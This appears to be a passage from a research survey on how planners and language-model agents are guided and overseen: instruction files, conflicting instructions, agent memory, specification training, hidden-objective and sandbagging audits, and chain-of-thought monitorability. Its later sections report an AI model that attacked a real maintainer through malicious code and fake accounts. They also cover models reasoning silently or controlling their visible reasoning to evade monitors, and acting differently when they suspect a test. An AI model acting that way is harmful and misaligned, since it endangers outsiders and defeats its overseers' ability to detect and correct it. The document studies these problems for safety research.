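The theorem covers only problems that satisfy the domain constraints, which people write. The Spanner domain model alone allows side roads, circular routes and fewer spanners than nuts. The constraints exclude these by requiring, among other things, that the locations form a one-way line and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the constraints, the theorem would be false. At each location, the plan moves the man to the first connected location found, so a side road could lead him into a dead end with no way back.

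If the constraints are too loose, they admit a problem that the plan cannot solve, so no proof exists and the user at least learns that something is wrong. Constraints that are too strict are more dangerous because the proof succeeds but covers fewer problems than the user believes. If the constraints contradict each other, no problem satisfies them, and the theorem is true of any program, even one that always returns an empty plan. The six test problems would expose the empty plan, but they might not reveal a constraint that is merely too narrow. Stein and colleagues wrote their constraints by studying problem generators, example problems and domain descriptions, which takes judgment that the kernel cannot check.

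People also supply invariants, which are facts that hold at the start and stay true after every action. In Spanner, for example, every nut is either loose or tightened. The language model could derive these invariants itself, but supplying them makes its proof easier. It still has to prove that each action preserves them, which would expose any invariant that an action can break. This check might not expose an unnecessary invariant, such as "there are at most five spanners". No action creates a spanner, so the proof would succeed, but the theorem would cover only problems with five or fewer spanners.

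Like PRODIGY's explanations, the proof inherits any error in the domain model. It also does not guarantee a short plan. The Spanner plan picks up every usable spanner, even if there are a hundred spanners and only two nuts to tighten.

### Code for tasks without a domain model

Ordinary office work on a computer has no list of preconditions and effects that could be used in a proof. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models write scripts for recurring tasks, such as turning the background of every slide in a presentation blue. An agent first attempts the task once, and a model turns its actions into a script. A loop then runs the script, looks for the step that went wrong and revises the code. The finished script specifies the order of steps, the loops and the branches. It still calls a neural network to find a button on the screen or to judge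 whether "slide is solid blue" is true, so some of the guidance remains embedded in the network.

With Claude Opus 5, the scripts succeeded in all three runs on 72.0% of 361 tasks. An agent that planned every step anew did so on 68.4%, and each of its runs cost 217 times as much as a script run, not counting the one-time cost of writing the script.

Language models also check the scripts here, using screenshots and the final state of the computer to decide whether each script worked. Their judgments are a weak substitute for a proof. Across two sets of tasks and two models, only 42% to 77% of the scripts they accepted were reliable. The method also did worse on longer tasks. On tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the scripts averaged 970 lines and succeeded in all three attempts on 16.8% of tasks, compared with 22.4% for the agent.

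### Whether explicit guidance is readable

All this guidance is explicit, but some of it is very hard to read. Compare two of the policies that Drexler and colleagues learned for Autoscale:

| | Blocksworld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5 | 182 |
| Choose rules | 0 | 50 |
| Modes | 4 | 125 |
| Features | 4 | 64 |
| Cost of learning | $1.22 | $72.56 |
| Test problems solved | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

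A person can work through the five rules in an afternoon but, as with VIPER's deeper trees, has little chance of understanding the 182 rules as a whole. Despite its length, the 182-rule policy did not perform well. A separate 18-rule Sokoban policy, learned for the competition problems, solved 40 of 90, though the two sets of problems are not directly comparable.

The number of rules also depends on the features that the rules can use. Most features in these policies describe single objects or pairs, but some are database-style queries that can relate three or more objects. When Drexler and colleagues removed the queries, the policy for Rovers, a competition domain, grew from 28 rules to 91 and still solved all 90 problems. A policy may therefore be short because its features are complex, as in the blocks-world policy, which relied on a definition of a well-placed block.

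Comments can help readers understand and check these programs. Corrêa and colleagues require each heuristic to begin with a summary and a list of assumptions. The list for R1's Spanner program includes the assumption that the man is called "bob". If he has another name, the program returns infinity for every state, and a planner that discards such states will report that the problem has no solution. A reader can find this fault in seconds, whereas a similar dependence in a network's weights might go unnoticed for a long time. The Lean plan avoids this fault by looking for an object of the type "man". *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) goes further and has the model justify its design in comments at the top of the file. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), a comment in one long C++ program identifies it as a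 variant of FF's heuristic, so readers don't have to work that out.

Comments and written descriptions of code can also be wrong. Corrêa and colleagues write in their paper that the blocks-world heuristic adds 1 for a misplaced block itself, but the code adds 2. The error is harmless, but it shows that even experts can misdescribe a program of under 100 lines.

A proof reduces how much a person has to read. The language model added 46 definitions and lemmas to write the Spanner proof, but the kernel checks them, so an auditor doesn't have to read them. The auditor still has to read the specification, which consists of the theorem, the constraints and the invariants, and decide whether it describes the problems that will actually occur. The Sokoban policy has no such proof of success, but its proof of termination is as good as the one for the five-rule policy. An engineer who changes one of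 its 182 rules can rerun the termination test without understanding the other 181.

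## Written instructions for language-model agents

A planner runs a heuristic or policy exactly as coded, but most written guidance for language-model agents is ordinary prose, which the model reads along with the task and has to interpret.

### Forms of written guidance

A system prompt is text that the operator, the company or person running the agent, places before the conversation. It usually describes the agent's job and the limits on what it may do. Software projects also keep instruction files for agents in their code repositories. Over 60,000 open-source repositories contain such a file, often named AGENTS.md, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The sample files in *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, a manual page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, include instructions to run the tests after every change to JavaScript code and never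 to replace access keys without notifying the security team.

A skill is a reusable package for one kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains prose instructions, and the package can also include scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections. A skill resembles an HTN method, but an agent judges whether a skill applies and can leave out steps, whereas SHOP2 uses a method only when its precondition holds and then works through all the subtasks.

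Agents also work from lists of subgoals. Codex has a tool for this, update_plan, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has TodoWrite. The agent writes the list and ticks off the items, but the list does not stop it from skipping one.

The surrounding software combines these texts into the model's input, which can differ from the files a reviewer reads. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes certain comments from its instruction files before passing them to the model. By default it also ignores a project's AGENTS.md if the developer has added a private CLAUDE.local.md, so private notes can disable the shared rules on that developer's machine. Codex stops adding files once their total size reaches 32 KiB. Both programs can show which files they have loaded, and a reviewer needs that list as well as the files.

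### How an instruction differs from a planner's rule

When a state breaks one of TLPlan's rules, the planner drops that branch, and anyone who knows the rule and the state can predict this.

The instruction about access keys has no such mechanism behind it. It becomes part of the model's input and makes some outputs more likely and others less. To follow it, the model has to identify that a particular command replaces a key, detect that nobody has told the security team, and give the instruction more weight than a user's request to finish the job. Any of these steps can fail even if the instruction stays the same, so an auditor who reads it can learn what its author wanted but not what the agent will do.

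Because a language model interprets its instructions, it can apply the instruction about keys to a command that the instruction's author had never heard of, and it may recognize a reasonable exception. TLPlan needs a formal definition of every term in a rule, and it applied the good-tower rule even when the table had room for three blocks and the rule made no sense. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends separate software for blocking actions.

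### Conflicting instructions

Instructions in the system prompt usually take precedence over the user's, and the user's take precedence over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a more detailed order. The Model Spec, a specification that OpenAI writes for its models and also uses in training, gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules at the top, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but they can change many of the defaults below. For example, a user who asks for a roast should get one, even though a default policy discourages abuse.

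According to Mintlify's guide to AGENTS.md, the instruction file closest to the code the agent is editing takes precedence over other files, and the user's chat messages take precedence over all files. Suppose a general file contains an instruction to run "npm test", and a file in the payments folder contains one to run "make test-payments" instead. Codex puts both files into the prompt, with the payments file after the general one, and the model has to infer that the later instruction applies. Claude Code also combines its files, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions conflict, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily."

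Conflicts are easier to detect between a planner's rules than between a language model's instructions. TLPlan finds no plan if its rules exclude every path, and Soar reports an impasse. A language model given conflicting instructions normally just follows one of them.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested which instruction a model follows when several conflict. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give conflicting instructions, and reviewed the results. They scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. In one scenario, the operator, a repository file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different naming style for data fields. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which the usual order of priority ranks lowest.

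The wording stayed the same across tests while the position and the type of message changed. These are the ranges across the models in each family:

| Model family | Operator's instruction, placed first, beats a later one | Later instruction wins when neither is the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 69–89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 60–81% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 51–58% |

The Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever instruction came last, and were even less likely to follow an early instruction if it came from the operator. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the operator above the user, which probably explains part of the difference between gpt-oss and Qwen 3. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, however, every model followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. At most 3% of replies mentioned a conflict, so users would rarely learn that the model had not followed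 an instruction.

Most of these instructions were single lines, and proprietary models may behave differently, though they also had trouble in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7% on these tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.5% after scoring over 99% on tests with two levels. Newer models may do better, but a high score on a two-level test is weak evidence that an agent can handle many sources of instructions.

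### Whether repository files and skills help

Gloaguen and colleagues gave four coding agents the same tasks with and without an instruction file. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, which collects problems from popular open-source projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written instruction files. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
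|---|---|---|
| written by a model, SWE-bench tasks | −0.5 points | +20% |
| written by a model, new tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| written by developers, new tasks | +2.4 points | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The agents followed the files and so ran more tests and read more code, which is largely why costs rose. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may come from the repositories, because a project whose file mentions uv probably uses it anyway. Most of the files contained overviews of the code, but these did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

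Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reported a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53% without the file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. In the runs that nearly succeeded, Khatri found programming mistakes rather than gaps in the agent's knowledge of the project.

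The files can still change how an agent works. One repository's file said that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and an analysis Khatri had not planned, but it shows that the files can be useful in a way that success rates don't measure. A team may want its conventions followed even if the agent solves no more tasks.

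Skills have a larger measured effect. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, and skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 29 points in natural science but 12 in software engineering, perhaps because the models had already learned most of what the software skills contained. The researchers gave each agent the right skills, but *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when agents have to choose which skills to load from a set that includes irrelevant ones.

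### Policies in customer service

In tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench, an agent handles customer requests under a written policy for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A second language model plays the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tau2-bench tasks it uses into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a correct change, such as rebooking a flight.

The score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. As *CXBench* (2026) points out, an agent can reach that state while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer has explicitly confirmed it. A high score is therefore only partial evidence that the agent followed the written procedure. CXBench scores the procedure separately, using fixed checks for the order of steps and the agent's authority to take them, and a language model for questions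 of meaning.

The benchmarks have other faults. *J-tau* (2026) finds that some tau-bench tasks have no solution or no single correct result, and that the method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a release of tau2-bench with more than 75 corrected tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are hard to compare.

### Knowing the rules of a game

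An agent may understand an instruction and still be unable to use it. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games, played by clicking and dragging on the screen. In one experiment, when GPT-5.6 Sol received a card with the rules of each game, the share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions that ended with the agent stating every rule correctly, it left levels unsolved.

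One of the games, Bolt Unscrew, shows why. The player removes boards by moving their screws into free holes. A screw that moves without releasing a board uses up a hole, and when no holes are left, the level is lost. The agent knew that a screw needs an empty hole, but in 28 of 55 moves that lost a level this way, it had wrongly predicted that the move would release a board.

The card supplied a domain model but no control knowledge to guide the choice among moves, such as "keep one hole free unless the next move releases a board." The result is therefore weak evidence against written control knowledge. It does show that an agent's ability to recite rules is a poor test of whether it can act on them.

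### Instructions for teams of agents

The effect of an instruction also depends on which agents receive it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

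A team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for teams than for single agents, although both had the same written goals. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team's instructions and structure:

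- **Group chat:** all the agents could discuss the work. This helped somewhat with two models.
- **Review:** another agent had to approve each part. This did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety.
- **Shared responsibility:** every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. This did not close the gap either.
- **Safety lead:** one programmer had this responsibility and could change any file. This worked well with three of the five models.
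- **Safety specification:** the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work. This helped modestly and inconsistently.

The most reliable arrangement combined the lead and the specification. It brought the teams up to the level of single agents with every model.

Transcripts suggest an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and they estimated how much of each difference those three behaviors explain. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

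| Arrangement | Difference | Difference after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| single agent | +24.1 | +3.9 |
| group chat | +12.5 | +3.2 |
| safety lead | +26.4 | +6.4 |
| safety specification | +15.2 | +14.4 |
| lead and specification | +31.8 | +12.0 |

Naming a lead helped mostly because it got someone to check the whole program. The specification hardly changed how often anyone checked, but it probably made the individual programmers more cautious.

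The evidence is weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance accuracy against page views. The combined arrangement again did best, but with Opus 4.6 it still left the team 8 points behind, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic. The language model that classified the transcripts was given each run's outcome, although it had to support every judgment with a quotation.

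In these tests, "every programmer is responsible for safety" was a weaker instruction than "this programmer is responsible for safety," though a reviewer could easily mistake it for the stronger one.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Many agents save notes after a task and read them before later ones. Claude Code stores build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of these notes in every session, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) has the agent write each lesson as a situation, an error and the correct action. For example, an agent that presents costs should not add them up itself if the tool already provides a total. Such a lesson looks much like one of PRODIGY's control rules, except that no proof supports it.

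*ReasoningBank* (2025) draws general strategies from successes and failures, and reports consistent improvements. Agents do worse when they write guidance before they have any experience of the task. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before solving a task, success fell by 8 to 12 points compared with using no skills. Some agents never opened their skills, and some skills contained errors presented as fact. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) scored 60.7% by repeatedly optimizing an agent's skills, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people and 45.5% for no skills.

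A lesson can also be wrong about the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues had agents retry lost levels of Bolt Unscrew with no memory of the failed attempt, with its full history, or with a summary the agent had written. None of the 126 retries succeeded. All 24 summaries the researchers examined attributed the loss to a misplaced click or missing information, and none mentioned that the free holes had run out. Fifteen included an instruction to resume the failed attempt.

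Even an accurate lesson may not apply to other tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that a lesson can help with the task it came from and harm performance on others, much as Huang and colleagues' rule about unloading packages would fail in a network with hubs. Lessons also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents whose earlier experience comes from an old version of a tool. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, but 88% of the time when researchers had written the history and included a step that checks the result. Tests that use such histories can therefore understate the risks of memory.

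A reviewer can read these notes, compare them with the current tools, and delete any that are wrong. Finding out whether a note affects the agent is harder. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of agents in four systems. Performance fell sharply when they scrambled or replaced records of complete past attempts, but changing the short lessons usually made little difference. In ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four sets of web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless characters barely lowered it. The agents benefited from having a block of text there, but apparently not from its content. A reviewer who saw a sensible lesson and a higher success rate could easily conclude, wrongly, that the lesson's content had caused the improvement.

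*MemoSync* (2026) gives reviewers a verdict on each note after every run: violated, shaped the agent's actions, not applicable, or no visible effect. In its example, the agent enters a charge as 12.5 instead of 1250 cents, and the audit marks the relevant note as violated. The user can then make the note mandatory for the next run, which guarantees that it is in the agent's working memory but not that the agent will obey it. A language model assigns the verdicts by reading the transcript, which cannot show what the agent would have done without the note.

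A better test is to remove some of the lessons and run the agent again. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) finds that agents misjudge which of their lessons are worth keeping. Its method runs the agent with random subsets of the lessons, estimates how much each one contributes to success, and uses those estimates to decide which to keep. Like COMPOSER's test for control rules, this measures each lesson's effect when others are present, but the estimates hold only for the model and the kinds of tasks tested.

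## Guidance trained into language models and what overseers can see of it

A model receives instruction files and saved notes only when it runs. Much of what an agent does without being told comes from training, and the large AI companies now train their models on a specification, a written statement of how the system should behave. Anyone can read a published specification, but in a new task the model is guided by what training left in its weights, and an auditor has to find out how closely that learned guidance matches the specification.

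### From a document to weights

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its o1 reasoning models. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment*. Suppose one clause of a specification forbids helping people break into computers they do not own. Training on that clause goes roughly like this:

1. Developers collect prompts to which the clause is relevant. Some are harmful, and some only look harmful, such as a request from a person locked out of their own laptop.
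2. A model answers each prompt with the clause in front of it. Before answering, it writes out reasoning that refers to the clause.
3. A second model, the judge, also reads the clause and scores the answers. Developers discard those with low scores.
4. Developers delete the clause from the prompts and train the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The model now has to produce the same reasoning without the text.
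5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the clause, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge does not see the reasoning in this round, because rewarding it could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

No person writes the example answers used in training. The o1 models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers than earlier models, and they refused fewer harmless requests.

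Anthropic started from a related method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to a short list of principles, then trained it on the revisions. The model also compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but it mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. Anthropic's models use it to generate training material, including conversations where it applies, answers that follow it, and rankings of alternative answers.

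OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority, but notes in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic also acknowledges that training may not produce the character its constitution describes.

The text can lose some of its meaning at every step. The prompts cover only some of the situations a clause is meant for, the judge may misread the clause, and many rules in the weights could produce the same scores. For example, if every off-limits computer in the training prompts belongs to a named victim, a model could learn to refuse only when the prompt names a victim. Blackbox's learned unloading rule had the same weakness, but a person could read that rule and see which case it missed.

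Editing this guidance is also less direct than editing a planner's. Deleting a SHOP2 method affects the next plan, while deleting a clause from a constitution has no effect until the company trains again, which can also change other behavior.

Behavioral tests can show whether training on a specification had an effect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models on a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. In tests built to provoke covert actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this suspicion alone reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside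 the tests.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test how well auditors examine trained guidance by planting some in a model and having the auditors look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted the objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users.

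They first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts on the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that researchers can try to label.

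It is unclear how much each kind of access contributed, because there were only four teams and the winners had both weights and data. The data probably helped a great deal, since the invented documents described the flaws in plain English. If an objective arises because training happened to reward it, there may be no such document.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent investigated the same model and identified the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another program combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Its auditing agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts, although tools that examine the network's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well by themselves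 did not help the agent. Behaviors that researchers had planted using example conversations were harder to find than those planted using documents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a similar game in December 2025 to study sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried to identify them. AISI evaluated ten detection methods, and the second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Training a model further on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

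In all these games, researchers had planted something specific and could check the auditors' answers against it. A company auditing its next model has no known answer to check against, so if the audit finds nothing, the company cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the audit missed it.

### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests exposed a tendency that nobody had deliberately planted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After its attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on the internet and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The attack did no harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests run under deliberately permissive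 conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulations without internet access. They used compaction, a feature of long tasks in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary alone. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

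From each edited summary, the researchers did two things. They let the model carry on with the task, and they separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. (A run counted as an attack if the model prepared one, even if it did not complete it.)

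A direct prohibition worked much better than facts that gave Mythos 5 a reason to stop, which had no visible effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). This is a poor result for a specification that relies on explaining reasons, although it comes from one model on one kind of task. AISI found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in another set of simulations. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, attacks fell substantially once the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

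Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of the incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The problem was more widespread in AISI's replays. Six of the seven models in its main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of the models.

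Direct questions are therefore a weak way to audit trained guidance, even when the model answers them correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to short questions than to long, difficult tasks. Asking about harm may also prompt the models to consider it, which they often did not do in writing on their own. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

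When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project named CLAUDE.md, which is an ordinary instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent and is equally consistent with a human programmer. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. They had no access to the training process, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, in which its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

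To see how common the behavior is, AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises that offered a chance to attack an outsider. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
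| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly chose not to attack because the attack looked difficult. It might attack if it were more capable or the target were easier. A tester who recorded only outcomes would miss this difference.

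The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in its successors' runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing such tests. GPT-6 Astra's output, by contrast, correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Although it was still breaking the limits of its task, it might behave more cautiously in a real system.

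### Visible reasoning as evidence

Much of this analysis relies on the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding the incident at all. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that checking this text for misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs.

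Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate steps, so a monitor can learn about the model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. This text is not a direct record of the network's computation. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires that the chain of thought reveal what the model used it to think about, and that the model be unable to do the dangerous task without it. The chain of thought does not have to be completely faithful, meaning an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, and the model may reason silently about harmless tasks.

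*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two properties that monitoring requires, legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed). A chain of thought can have both and still mislead. Mythos 5's reasoning was readable when it called the maintainer a simulated character, but a monitor that accepted this premise would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents for this reason.

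Overseers can see less of models' reasoning as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out steps. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve this way, measuring difficulty by the time a strong student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, gives about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and no more than about 6 minutes for any model tested before it. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, developers cannot easily avoid strengthening this ability, because better pretraining is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

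Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Researchers measure this by asking a model to solve a problem while keeping certain words or content out of its chain of thought. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models in an early 2026 OpenAI study succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI called the low scores good news, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. Scores rose later that year. Financial Express reports OpenAI's figures for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) as 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

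These tests measure what models can do when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. Long tasks, where an agent has the most opportunity to do damage, may still be easier to monitor than short ones. In the earlier OpenAI study, models had less control the longer they reasoned, and AISI found that even recent models struggle to leave something out over tens of thousands of words.

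Training can weaken the evidence too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that if developers reward reasoning for looking good, it may stop reflecting how the model decides. This can happen even if they score only the final answers, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. It can also happen over several model generations, if developers use the chain of thought to find and fix problems in training and the remaining problems are ones it does not show. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI hides the reasoning from the judge, which addresses only the most direct form of pressure on the reasoning.

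Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In simulations, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

### Whether tests and visible reasoning are enough for now

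In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI still call visible reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. The case for relying on it, together with behavioral tests, is that developers can measure its limits. If tests show that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching an attempt. Supporters can also cite AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes monitors that review both actions and reasoning as a core approach to oversight. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Zack Korman, who runs a company that builds monitoring systems, calls written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, according to Inc. Russia.

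The weak point in this argument is that it holds only "for now", because a finding that a model cannot reason silently about a dangerous task applies only to that model. Scores for silent reasoning and for control both rose several-fold with GPT-6 Astra, so developers would have to repeat the tests for every new model and could get different results.

Others want controls that work the same way whatever the model has learned. Inc. Russia reports that the software developer Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, partly because a model may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Avery Pennarun, head of the network company Tailscale, argues that companies should control agents' network access by the same principles they use for people. Both were discussing security, not model training, but their reasoning also applies to trained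 guidance. After the incident, AISI (2026) similarly concluded that its test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

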